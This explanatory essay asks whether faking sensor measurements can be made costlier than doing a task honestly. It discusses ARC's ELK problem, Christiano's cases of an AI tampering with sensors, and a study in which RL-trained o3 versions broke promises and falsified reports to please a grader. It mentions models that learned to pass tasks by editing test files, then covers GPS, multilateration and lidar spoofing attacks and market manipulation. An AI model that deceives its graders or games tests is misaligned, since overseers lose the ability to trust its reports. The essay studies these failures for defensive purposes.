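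The last proposal is that people could reject any plan that closely resembles an obvious fake. Faking a video requires specifying what it shows, so a slightly different plan might show something absurd. In Christiano's counterexample, an AI starts by installing a device that cuts power to its own motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a particular hash, a short code that changes if any action does. Altering action 34,279 then leaves the AI motionless instead of producing a visible fake.

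Christiano writes, "I'm only claiming that these failures are possible," and doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. In ARC's game, the person who proposes a method has to show that it can't fail, so an army of tiny machines counts as a valid objection. Someone choosing sensors for a real warehouse would need to know how likely such failures are.

This problem has been hard to get around. Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC awarded a total of $274,000 and learned some new tricks and counterexamples, but that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered.

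### Primes and Carmichael numbers

The reporter was supposed to draw on something that the predictor had already worked out. Christiano has also considered a stranger possibility, in which the predictor forecasts good readings without ever working out whether they will be real or fake. He illustrates it with the Fermat test, a quick way to check whether a number $n$ is prime. Pick a random whole number $a$ below $n$, raise it to the power $n$, and find the remainder after dividing by $n$. The number passes if

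$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n,$$

which means that the remainder is $a$ itself. Every prime passes for every $a$, and most other numbers soon fail.

A few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, also pass for every $a$. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. A number $n$ passes for every $a$ exactly when no prime divides it twice and, for each prime $p$ that divides it, $p - 1$ divides $n - 1$. Primes and Carmichael numbers meet this condition by different mechanisms. A prime meets it trivially, because its only prime divisor is itself, while 561 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

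There are 78,498 primes and 43 Carmichael numbers below one million, so someone who tests random numbers will probably never find a Carmichael number. But a search for a number with some additional property can find one immediately. Suppose a program looks for the smallest number above 3 that passes the test for every $a$ and has digits adding up to a multiple of 3. Those digits make the number divisible by 3, so no prime qualifies, and the program returns the Carmichael number 561.

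In the analogy, passing the test stands for a good sensor reading, a prime for a diamond that is really there, and a Carmichael number for a fake. The additional property stands for the difficulty of the job. When few real solutions satisfy it, a search for good readings is more likely to end at a fake. An AI could tamper with sensors without knowing that it is tampering. The program that returned 561 had no concept of a Carmichael number and only had to predict that the number would pass the test.

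Mathematicians do have better tests than Fermat's. If $n$ is an odd prime, the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 on division by $n$ are 1 and $n - 1$. But $67^2 = 4{,}489 = 8 \times 561 + 1$, so 561 can't be prime. The Miller–Rabin test looks for numbers like 67. Christiano points out that people had the Fermat test long before they found such tests in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into one of them automatically. A training process might likewise learn to predict good readings without learning anything that separates real ones from fakes.

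The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that this can't happen, and that an efficient method always exists for telling two sufficiently distinct mechanisms apart. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking whether the usual reason for a good reading still applies, and this proposal depends on something like that claim. Christiano doesn't know of any counterexamples. Prime numbers don't provide one, because better tests for them exist. He nevertheless puts the chance at about 20% that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. It would be a remarkable theorem, with consequences for number theory and much else. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence while nobody can define "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for others to search for them.

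Christiano presents the 20% as a guess. It does not imply an 80% chance that AI systems will tamper undetectably, because the general claim could fail over some oddity in number theory and still hold for every camera people build.

### The case for hardening the sensors

If nobody can find a general way to recognise tampering, people can fall back on making it harder than doing the task. Christiano himself makes much of the case for this approach. People could deploy many redundant sensors, study how each kind fails, and pay teams to attack them before any AI has a reason to. A fake succeeds only if it leaves no trace anywhere, because the defender needs just one reading that doesn't fit. Christiano finds it hard to imagine a human rebellion in the modern world succeeding without leaving a trace.

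The defenders would have AI systems too, and could use them to design sensors and look for weaknesses. The contest would then be between AI systems that plan with a predictor nobody can interpret and all the other AI systems, rather than between a superhuman planner and a human guard. Christiano thinks researchers have yet to thoroughly explore many promising ways to train the defending systems.

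Judging a plan is also easier than catching a rebellion in progress. Reviewers can take a fixed record of actions and observations, let AI systems argue over it, and reject the plan if the record contains anything odd that the AI could have avoided. If they reject one honest plan in three, the owner loses some time but keeps the diamond. Review works much less well if the AI can keep resubmitting plans. A type of fake that passes review 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, so the owner would have to treat each rejection as a reason for suspicion.

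Many of the most frightening plans involve an AI building another machine or hiring someone to do the tampering. Supervisors can watch for this kind of delegation. For example, they can recognise that an AI is ordering parts for a second robot, even if nobody can predict what that robot will do.

Cryptography might raise the corruption cost further. Suppose the diamond contains a light-powered chip with a secret key. A laser sends the chip a new random question many times a second, and the chip flashes back an answer that proves it has the key without revealing it. The camera records every exchange. Replaying old footage would fail because it contains the answers to old questions. A faker would have to extract the key, or relay each question to wherever the diamond has gone and bring back the answer before the next frame. The chip could also destroy the key if anyone tried to open it. If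 the cipher has no flaw, being better at planning does not help a faker guess a 256-bit key.

Hardware like this might hold out even against attackers far more capable than people. But it tracks only the chip, so a thief can defeat it by separating the diamond from the chip without disturbing the chip. The chip also destroys its key only if it detects the intrusion, so the defender still needs a sensor that the attacker can't fool, though a much smaller one. It's also unclear what anyone would attach a chip to if the task were to run a company well or keep a population healthy.

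ARC is pessimistic about distinguishing mechanisms, but on its view hardening measurements could still help. Christiano thinks that even if distinct mechanisms can be impossible to tell apart, people may be able to manage the problem for a long time, possibly even once AI systems are fairly superhuman.

Christiano has two reservations about relying on it. One is that the predictor may have learned to predict the stored files rather than what the cameras see, in which case altering the files is enough to fake the measurement. He also expects subtler ambiguities about what the predictor has learned, and an owner who hardens the sensors is relying on it to resolve all of them the right way. Adding sensors doesn't make that more likely, because their readings are stored in files too.

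The other reservation is about living in a world where the most capable AI systems would in a strong sense "want" to tamper, and only the balance of physical power would stop them. One mistaken assumption or outside shock could tip that balance. Christiano calls this a vague unease, and grants that careful analysis of the risks might dispel it. Banks have a similar relationship with the public, but bank robbers are not usually much cleverer than the people who design the vault, and a bank that loses its money can carry on the next day.

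### Whether training makes models pursue the grader's approval

The vault AI searches for good readings because its designers built it to. Most current language models have no separate search procedure, so experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training gives them a similar aim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

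When a grader rewards exactly what developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intent. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets. One set described a grader that rewards a compact style of Python loop and users who prefer the ordinary style. The other set swapped these preferences. Neither style is better, so if each copy tends to write in the style its own grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader. Giving the users the opposite preference matters because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users wanted what the grader rewards.

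On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earliest one did, whether the grader was opposed by the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was not uniform, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

The next experiment had higher stakes. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished.

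| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 trials, so chance can't explain the difference between the gaps. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports. Among the copies that had learned that the grader rewards honesty, the late version broke its promise 9% of the time and the early one 24%, which is somewhat encouraging. A model that follows its grader may behave very well under a good one, but its honesty then depends on the grading.

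The method also picked out models known to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. In the loop-style experiment, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. According to Redwood, Kimi K2.5 had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

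The comparison between early and late versions is fairly robust because both learned from the same documents, so a flaw in the documents should affect both. Højmark and colleagues also checked several other explanations, including that later versions absorb documents better, and found that none accounted for the change. But they studied one training run of one model family, mostly on short tasks, and the extra training might have changed more than what the models had learned about their graders.

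Even taken at face value, these results support only part of ARC's argument. They suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model prioritise the grader's verdict over its developers' wishes, but breaking a promise about a file-editing tool is very different from deceiving a network of independent sensors. The experiments did not measure how much harder it would have been for the models to fool ten sensors than one.

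In theory, the tendency should grow with more varied training, because a habit that earns reward in only one environment is reinforced only there, while working out what the grader wants earns reward in almost every environment. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to show that reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is diverse enough. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more diversity is needed, roughly following a power law. This is a hypothesis about real systems, since the result comes from the model's assumptions and not from trained networks.

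A model that seeks the grader's approval may be easier to manage than one with long-term plans of its own. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, such a model typically cares only about the reward for its current actions, so separate copies have no common goal to conspire over, and many would settle for something their developers could easily provide. This means the grader could sometimes make honesty more rewarding than faking. Redwood expects this advantage to matter most early on. It considers wildly superhuman systems of this kind an enormous risk, and thinks developers will eventually have to learn to avoid building them.

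## Whether a false picture must obey geometry and physics

An attacker who wants to fool a network of sensors has to corrupt enough of them and also make their false readings fit together, because the sensors are at particular places in the physical world. An attack that could fool any one sensor might therefore be unable to fool all of them at once. Satellite positioning is a good test of how much this constrains an attacker, because the geometry is exact, researchers have worked out what an attacker needs, and armed forces now fake satellite signals on a large scale.

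### How a receiver finds its position

A GPS satellite broadcasts its own position and the time. The signal travels about 300 metres per microsecond, so a receiver can tell how far away the satellite is from how late the signal arrives. Distances to three satellites would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock. It has a cheap one, and a clock error of one microsecond shifts every distance by 300 metres. What the receiver really measures is

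$$R_i = |S_i - L| + c\,\delta,$$

where $S_i$ is the position of satellite $i$, $L$ is the receiver's position, $\delta$ is its clock error and $c$ is the speed of light. Since $L$ has three coordinates and $\delta$ is a fourth unknown, the receiver needs four satellites.

Further satellites provide a check. *Navigating Turbulence* (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025) explains that an aircraft's receiver needs at least six satellites to identify and exclude a faulty one. The linear theory gives the same number, because six readings of four unknowns have a security index of at most 3, just enough to correct one false reading. But a receiver that picks up twelve satellites is much easier to fool than this count suggests, because all twelve signals reach it through the same antenna and one nearby transmitter can imitate them all.

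### One antenna, one false position

*On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks* (Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues, 2011) starts from the theft of a truck. The truck's GPS unit sits in a tamper-proof case and sends cryptographically authenticated reports to a monitoring centre. A thief who can't open the case or forge a report can still get close to the truck and broadcast false satellite signals, so that the unit calculates a false position and reports it with valid authentication.

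The same trick works on any number of receivers, but if all the false signals come from one antenna, every receiver calculates the same false position. A receiver at distance $D$ from the antenna gets each signal late by $D/c$. This adds the same distance to every $R_i$, which looks exactly like a clock error, so the delay changes the receiver's clock setting but not its calculated position. Encrypting the signals, as the military does, doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can capture the real signals, delay each one by a chosen amount and rebroadcast them. Chen, Dong and Duan confirmed the effect with off-the-shelf radio cards and consumer receivers in *Impacts of a Single GPS Spoofer on Multiple Receivers*.

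An attacker with a single antenna can fool additional receivers with almost no extra effort, but they will all report the same position. That is impossible for receivers at the bow and stern of a 200-metre ship. Measurement error aside, an owner who fits two receivers and knows the distance between them can detect any attack from a single antenna.

### Keeping the receivers in formation

A more careful attacker wants false positions that preserve the receivers' distances from one another and leave their clocks in agreement. This takes several transmitters, each imitating a different satellite. Suppose transmitter $i$ stands at $A_i$ and sends its signal with a delay $t_i$. For a receiver at $P_j$ to measure the value $R'_{ij}$ that belongs to its false position, the attacker needs

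$$|P_j - A_i| + c\,t_i = R'_{ij}.$$

The attacker controls the three coordinates of $A_i$ and the delay, and each receiver adds one equation that these four numbers must satisfy.

With two receivers, subtracting one equation from the other removes the delay:

$$|P_1 - A_i| - |P_2 - A_i| = R'_{i1} - R'_{i2}.$$

Sending the signal earlier or later changes both arrival times equally, so the attacker can change the difference between them only by moving the transmitter. In an example from Tippenhauer and colleagues, two receivers are 2 units apart and the attacker wants the pair to appear rotated by 90 degrees. One imitated satellite is 2 units from the first false position and about 2.83 from the second, so its transmitter must be 0.83 units nearer to the first receiver than to the second. The points that satisfy this form a curved surface, one half of a hyperboloid. A third receiver adds another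 such surface, and the transmitter must be on the curve where the two meet.

| Receivers to be kept in formation | Equations for each transmitter | Where the transmitter can stand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | anywhere |
| 2 | 2 | on a surface |
| 3 | 3 | on a curve |
| 4 | 4 | at one of two points at most |
| 5 or more | 5 or more | at one point |

This is the receiver's own problem in reverse. A receiver needs four satellites to fix four unknowns, and four receivers likewise fix a transmitter. (Receivers on a flat deck always leave a second point, the mirror image below the deck, but an attacker can seldom use it.)

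Some false pictures are physically impossible to produce. If two receivers are 10 metres apart, a signal can't travel more than 10 metres further to one than to the other. An attacker therefore can't make them report positions 50 metres apart in the direction of a satellite without putting their clocks out of step.

If the false positions keep the receivers' formation, however, a solution always exists. Some combination of shifting and turning moves the true positions to the false ones. Applying the reverse movement to each satellite's claimed position gives a place where a transmitter would work, because shifting and turning preserve distances. Tippenhauer and colleagues suggest hiding the exact position of at least one receiver, perhaps by keeping it moving around the vehicle, so that the attacker can't solve the equation for that receiver.

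How much this narrowing hinders the attacker depends on what else the receivers check. Civilian signals carry no proof of origin, and the standard receivers of 2011 did not test whether the satellites' claimed positions were plausible, so an attacker could put the transmitters anywhere convenient and invent satellite positions to match. If the receivers know the real orbits, the exact solution for five receivers puts each transmitter about 20,000 kilometres away, as far as the satellite itself.

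Because GPS measurements are imprecise, a fake transmitter can be much closer than the satellite it imitates. For receivers 10 metres apart, a transmitter 1 kilometre away in the right direction gives path differences within about 5 centimetres of the exact ones, whereas ordinary GPS distances are often wrong by metres. To shift a ship a few kilometres without changing its heading, an attacker would need something like a drone hovering roughly in line with each imitated satellite. The drones must be aligned more precisely when the receivers are farther apart. A drone 5 degrees out of line changes the path difference by up to 0.9 metres for receivers 10 metres apart, and by up to 9 metres for receivers 100 metres apart.

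False signals also need the right power and timing. When Tippenhauer and colleagues fed false signals by cable into one commercial receiver, a smooth takeover required them to be at least 2 decibels stronger than the real ones. Signals meant to come from different antennas had to line up to within 80 nanoseconds, the time a signal takes to travel 24 metres.

An attacker can avoid the geometric constraints by targeting each receiver separately, with an antenna right beside it or a narrow, shielded beam. Each receiver then accepts whatever its own antenna sends. But the number of antennas grows in proportion to the number of receivers, as the engineers' view predicts. The attacker will choose the cheaper option, either a few transmitters in awkward places or many in easy ones.

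### Detection with real errors

Comparing receivers' positions is harder in practice than in theory, since two unspoofed receivers 3 metres apart may each be wrong by more than 3 metres. Jansen, Tippenhauer and Pöpper (2016), in *Multi-receiver GPS Spoofing Detection*, built the first working version of the formation check. They found that receivers close together tend to have the same errors at the same time. This lack of independence helps the defender, because shared errors cancel when positions are compared. The distance between the receivers is therefore more reliable than either position, and they can be placed much closer together than earlier work had assumed.

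Ideally, a grader would recover the true position as well as raise an alarm. Stenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Results on GNSS Spoofing Mitigation Using Multiple Receivers*, modified receivers to track the real and false versions of each satellite's signal at once. If several signals show the same pattern of differences between receivers, they probably come from one antenna, and the program discards them. In simulations with seven satellites and two receivers 20 metres apart, the program correctly kept six of the seven real signals within 30 seconds. It accepted no false signals at that distance, and only occasional ones when the receivers were 5 metres apart and it had ten seconds of data. Adding receivers helped most when they were close together.

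They then tried it outdoors at a Swedish test range, against a transmitter that replayed real signals from about 900 metres away. The method worked only while both the real and replayed signals were strong enough to track. A powerful transmitter drowns out the real signals, so the method can't recover them. The method also assumes a single false antenna, so neither the simulations nor the outdoor test covers an attacker who uses several.

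Phones and cars could provide many more receivers without anybody installing them. *GNSS Spoofing Detection by Crowdsourcing Double Differential Pseudorange Spatial Distribution* (Chen and Wang, 2024) simulates a method that checks how widely the measurements from such a crowd are spread. If one spoofing antenna has captured every receiver, they all seem to be in one place and the spread shrinks. With ten receivers in a 50-metre square and a limit of one false alarm in a thousand, the method failed to detect the attack. Doubling either the number of receivers or the sides of the square greatly improved detection. With 20 receivers in a 100-metre square, the method detected nearly every attack, even with moderately bad reflections from buildings.

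A rival method that compares receivers two at a time improved with a larger area but not with more receivers, because adding receivers didn't change the proportion of widely separated pairs. So the benefit of a denser network depends partly on how the grader combines the readings. Adding sensors to the same area can help very little if the evidence comes from the distances between them.

Modest falsehoods were also much harder to detect. Chen and Wang simulated 100 receivers in a 1-kilometre square, some of them captured. Detection was almost certain when the false position lay well outside the square and fewer than 90% of the receivers were captured, but the detection rate peaked at just over 50% when the false position lay inside.

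### Many ground stations and one aircraft

Air traffic controllers can locate an aircraft by multilateration, in which several ground stations record when its signal arrives and a computer works out where the signal came from. Engineers have promoted this as a check on the positions that aircraft report for themselves. A single transmitter on the ground can't easily imitate an aircraft, because its signal would reach the stations in the wrong order.

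Moser, Leu and colleagues (2016), in *Investigation of Multi-Device Location Spoofing Attacks on Air Traffic Control*, used several synchronised radios instead and attacked the OpenSky Network, a volunteer system for tracking aircraft. The timing errors of the false signals were indistinguishable from those of real aircraft. But each radio has a slightly different frequency and its own irregularities when it starts to transmit, so signals supposedly from one aircraft carried the fingerprints of several radios. A detector based on these differences raised no false alarms and missed fewer than 1% of attacks.

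Commercial systems were harder to fool at first. In *Universal Spoofing of Real-World Aircraft Multilateration*, Senn, Tresoldi and colleagues (2025) set up two of them, with nine ground stations at five locations, and could not make a false aircraft appear on either. Both systems relied on older types of message that aircraft send in reply to radar, and the attack had left these messages out. After they added four kinds of message and chose false positions that suited the stations' layout, the attack worked on both systems, and on one the false aircraft appeared within five seconds.

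They put the hardware cost at about $1,500 per targeted station, so fooling five stations takes about $7,500 and considerable skill. A real attack would probably be harder than this suggests, because for legal and safety reasons they transmitted inside shielded boxes connected to the stations, and so did not have to find a hidden spot with a clear line to each one. In a dense network, an aircraft that only five stations detect should also look suspicious, but only if the software counts the lack of detections at other stations as evidence.

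Senn and colleagues tested two systems by mistiming some signals. One still produced positions when the timing was off by 75 microseconds, equivalent to an error of 22 kilometres. The other flagged a false aircraft once the mistiming reached 1.5 microseconds, or 450 metres. An attacker therefore has to obey the laws of physics only as precisely as the grader checks. Neither manufacturer could tell a well-timed fake from a real aircraft by its timing, although one later found another difference in the radio signal.

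Making a real aircraft appear in the wrong place on the screen was harder than inventing one. The real aircraft kept transmitting, so the displayed track jumped or wavered between the true and false paths. To hide that, an attacker would have to jam the true messages at every station. A false picture that adds an object has fewer genuine readings to contradict it than one that replaces a real object.

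### Overlapping lidars

Self-driving cars often carry several lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses and map the surroundings as a cloud of points. An attacker can hide a real obstacle by firing a laser at a lidar so that the obstacle's points appear either behind the obstacle or so close to the sensor that the software discards them. *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks* (Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues, 2025) simulates both attacks on cars with one, two and three lidars covering the same scene.

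When an attack displaced up to 400 points on each vehicle, the car with one lidar detected only about 30% of the vehicles, while the cars with two or three detected over 99%. The attack's success rate was about 75% lower with two lidars than with one, and 83% lower with three. For the attack that removed points, the reductions were about 65% and 83%. The results for pedestrians are much weaker evidence, because the single-lidar car detected fewer than 5% of them even without an attack.

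The attacker targeted only one lidar, so the experiment shows that an uncorrupted sensor can fill in what a corrupted one misses, but not how hard it is to corrupt two consistently. The software merged the points from all the lidars without checking whether they agreed, so an obstacle visible to any lidar stayed visible. This is like taking the maximum of several thermometer readings, and it should have the same drawback. Extra lidars make an obstacle harder to hide but give an attacker more places to insert a phantom one, unless the software also detects that the other lidars' beams pass through the phantom's location.

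### Interference on a large scale

The single-antenna attack has become common, and its geometric flaw makes it easy to spot from outside. Felux and colleagues looked for it in aircraft position broadcasts recorded by more than 7,000 OpenSky receivers. They searched for impossible movements, then kept only the false locations that several aircraft shared. They found 1,000 to 1,500 flights a day reporting false positions in mid-2024, and about 500 a day late in the year.

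In December 2024, Felux and colleagues found over 3,000 flights in the Baltic region whose reported positions had jumped to Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave. Aircraft at similar heights should lose the real signals at a similar distance from the transmitter sending the false ones, so the team fitted a circle to the last good positions. The circle's centre was also in Kaliningrad. The team could therefore roughly locate the transmitter from the pattern of disruption across several countries. Their method would miss an attack on a single aircraft, which leaves no cluster of affected flights.

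The war with Iran then spread GPS interference at sea. On 28 February 2026, as the United States and Israel began their strikes, it disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 ships. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that some appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that in November interference was still affecting up to 1,000 ships a day near the Strait of Hormuz, and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. The problem extends well beyond the Gulf, according to a Georgia Tech study of ships worldwide described in RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026).

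These numbers are weak evidence of how hard it is to make somebody believe a false picture. Militaries mostly want to throw drones and missiles off course, and merchant ships are bystanders. A ridiculous position does that as well as a plausible one, so the attacker only needs to make the readings useless, which is easier than making them believable.

### Checks from a different quantity

In March 2026, ships off the United Arab Emirates falsely appeared to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz, rather than bunching together. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the ship-tracking company MarineTraffic established that the movements weren't real because they conflicted with the ships' reported headings and with other vessels' movements. A heading normally comes from a compass, which false satellite signals don't turn.

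More satellites would have helped less. Felux and colleagues note that using Galileo, the European system, as well as GPS defeats a crude attack on one system, but that attacking both is straightforward. Both work by timing radio signals, so similar equipment can fake either. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and turning without any outside signal, and most airliners have successfully used theirs to detect and reject false GPS positions. However, the aircraft's computer has to compare the GPS position with the inertial estimate before combining them, because an undetected false position would contaminate the estimate that was supposed to expose it.

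The choice of quantity also matters. In the Paris case, the humidity reading could expose someone who typed in a false temperature, but not someone who used a hairdryer, because it changes both readings together.

To detect the hairdryer, a grader needs to measure quantities that it doesn't change. A sunshine sensor would show that the evening sun could not have supplied the heat. A warm air mass would probably have changed the wind and the amount of water vapour in the air, whereas a hairdryer doesn't change the amount of vapour. Each of these quantities adds a condition that the attacker must meet, but a second thermometer in the same enclosure does not. As with the transmitters, the attack becomes difficult when the conditions outnumber the things the attacker can adjust.

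Unusual weather can break the normal patterns linking physical quantities in the open air without any tampering, so a grader who treats every mismatch as fraud will reject some genuine readings. These patterns are also looser than the geometry of radio signals, so more false readings can fit them.

### Changing the numbers afterwards

The main objection is that an attacker who changes the data after measurement doesn't have to put anything in the right place. Someone with access to the ship's computer can add 5 kilometres to all five receivers' positions with one line of code, which keeps their positions relative to each other correct without using any drones. ARC's worry about whoever controls a datacenter's files is a broader version of this objection.

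In late November 2026 a tanker named *Khat Shekan* appeared on ship-tracking sites, apparently sailing past the American blockade of Iran. The ship did not exist, and somebody had forged its position reports without needing to fool a GPS receiver. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reported that the tanker had no track record and an unlikely route. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) reported that the monitoring firm TankerTrackers declared it fictitious within hours, and that satellite images showed no vessel making the reported movements.

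The forged numbers still have to agree with one another and with every record the forger can't reach, such as the satellite images. The forger can easily make their own numbers agree, because a computer can simulate the whole scene and generate matching readings with realistic errors. Physics still determines which numbers the forger has to change, but the difficulty now lies in reaching the records that other people hold.

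A grader can prevent an attacker from faking readings just by editing the data if each sensor cryptographically signs its readings as it takes them. The grader still needs a formation check, because authentic reports can give a false position, as the stolen truck's did, and the check needs signatures so that nobody can edit the positions before they are compared. With both, an attacker has to steal the signing keys, tamper with the sensors, or get the transmitters into the right places. Galileo's signals now include some authentication of the satellites' own data, which should also make it harder to invent satellite positions that let an attacker transmit from a convenient spot.

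## Whether measuring for longer makes faking harder

Somebody who has stolen a sensor's signing key can forge a year of readings almost as cheaply as a minute of them. Somebody who holds a heater beside the sensor has to stay there for as long as the lie lasts. Corruption cost therefore has two parts, a one-off cost of gaining control of the measurement and a running cost of keeping up the lie. Measuring for longer raises only the running cost. If the one-off cost is $F$ and the running cost is $r$ per hour, a lie that lasts $T$ hours costs

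$$F + rT.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a heater costs €200 to buy and set up and €50 an hour to keep in place, while hacking the sensor's software costs €30,000 and keeping access costs €1 an hour.

| How long the lie must last | Cost with a heater | Cost through the software |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | €210 | €30,000 |
| 1 day | €1,400 | €30,024 |
| 30 days | €36,200 | €30,720 |
| 1 year | €438,200 | €38,760 |

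Measuring for a month instead of twelve minutes makes faking about 146 times as expensive. But after about 25 days, faking the measurement through the software becomes the cheaper method, and each extra day of measuring then adds only €24 to the cost. If the faker already controls the software, perhaps because their own company runs it, even the first month adds very little.

The risk of discovery also grows with time, but more for some people than others. A person with a heater beside a runway is more likely to be discovered with every hour they stay. An intruder in the software usually faces most of the risk at the start, because a change that passes the operator's checks on Monday will probably pass them on Tuesday, unless somebody changes the checks. If each day instead carried an independent 1% chance of discovery, the intruder's chance of lasting a year would be under 3%.

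### Averaging over a window

A grader can force the faker to keep up the interference for longer by grading an average. An excess of $\Delta$ that lasts for a time $t$ moves the mean over a window $T$ by $\Delta t/T$. The Paris spike, roughly 5 °C for 12 minutes, would have moved the daily mean by only 5 × 12/1,440, or about 0.04 °C. To move the mean by 1 °C, the faker would have to keep up the 5 °C for 4 hours and 48 minutes. A 12-minute burst would have to add 120 °C, which even the simplest plausibility check would reject. But someone who controls the software can add 1 °C to every reading, however long the window is.

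Averaging also changes what the grader is measuring, since a daily mean is a poor measure of how hot the afternoon got. One compromise is to use the day's highest hourly mean, which the same 12 minutes could raise by at most 1 °C.

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract is a practical test of averaging. It pays $1 if Bitcoin ends the five minutes at or above its starting price. Until August 2026 it settled on single snapshots of the price, so a trader who held the contract needed to move the price only for an instant. Dai and colleagues at Stanford and Singapore Management University compared trading before and after the contract's launch in February. On Binance, the largest crypto exchange, net buying or selling in the final ten seconds rose by about 50%. When the bet was still close to even, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused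 by real news should have lasted.

The snapshot combined prices from many exchanges, but a large enough push on the price at one exchange could still move the combined figure. The prices were not independent measurements, because traders constantly profit from price gaps between exchanges and so keep the prices together.

Dai and colleagues then picked out the tenth of the five-minute periods with the largest final burst of trading, about 1,600 periods in two months. When the market gave one side at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the end and the burst went against that side, the favourite lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in ordinary periods. Out of 243,000 accounts, the 821 suspected of manipulation made $8.2 million in the periods with a burst and roughly broke even in the rest. Part of that sum may be luck, because Dai and colleagues identified the suspects by their profits.

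Polymarket began settling on a 30-second average price on 7 August and a 60-second average a week later. A ten-second push now moves the settlement price a sixth as far as it moves the underlying price.

| | 79 days before the switch | 79 days with the 60-second average |
|---|---|---|
| Favourites with at least a 90% chance that lost when a push went against them | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| The same sort of favourites that lost in ordinary periods | 0.7% | 2.0% |
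| Profit of 921 suspected accounts in periods with a push | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

The collapse in profits is less reliable evidence than the drop in the success rate. Dai and colleagues chose the 921 accounts because they had done well before the switch, so some would probably have done worse afterwards anyway, and manipulators could have opened new accounts. The success rate has neither problem because it covers every large push, whoever made it. Press coverage of the research in July may have deterred some traders, but that wouldn't explain why the remaining pushes stopped working.

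A trader could try to hold the price up for the whole minute. Some trading moved to earlier in the minute, but Dai and colleagues found that it wasn't concentrated in the near-even periods, when it would be most profitable. Periods with heavy one-sided trading across the minute also transferred hardly more money per dollar traded than other periods. Cost is a likely reason, because a push fades within seconds and the trader would have to keep buying.

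Lengthening the contract also seems to help, though the evidence is weaker than for averaging. Fifteen-minute contracts also settled on a snapshot, but trading in their last ten seconds rose by only about 7%, and the price didn't bounce back. The price usually moves further from its starting point over fifteen minutes than over five, so a given push is less likely to change the result. This can't be the whole explanation, because if the price follows a random walk, its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time, which would make close finishes only about 42% rarer. The fifteen-minute figures also come from the months before the five-minute contract launched, when traders may not yet have discovered this way of manipulating the result.

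### Gaps in the measuring

A faker doesn't have to keep up the fake while nobody is measuring. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many of its monitoring sites for airborne particles take readings on only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. The agency estimated in 1993 that a site on this schedule costs about $21,000 a year, against $41,000 for daily monitoring. The readings help decide whether a county meets the national standard. If it doesn't, its factories face stricter rules and it can lose federal highway money.

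Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to check air quality on the five days in every six without monitoring. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning, regardless of the EPA's monitoring schedule. Zou compared monitored with unmonitored days around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Weather and ordinary business don't follow a six-day cycle, so a difference in air quality between monitored and unmonitored days should come from the schedule.

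Particle pollution was on average 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekends and weekdays. Pollution was about the same on each of the five unmonitored days. The gap between monitored and unmonitored days exceeded 7% when the county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and it was close to zero when recent air had been good.

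Zou's further checks make the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days hard to explain innocently. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day or monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites that closed, the gap disappeared after the closure, although the national monitoring schedule continued. Air on the former monitoring days became dirtier, while the other days hardly changed, so the gap had come from brief clean-ups on monitoring days. Local governments may have helped to arrange these clean-ups, as they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running.

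The monitors themselves gave accurate readings in all this. The air really was cleaner on those days, and the mistake was to treat them as typical. With a gap of 1.6%, the true average is about 1.3% higher than the recorded one, and with a gap of 7% it is nearly 6% higher. (The satellite sees the whole column of air at one time of day, so the gap at ground level may be different.)

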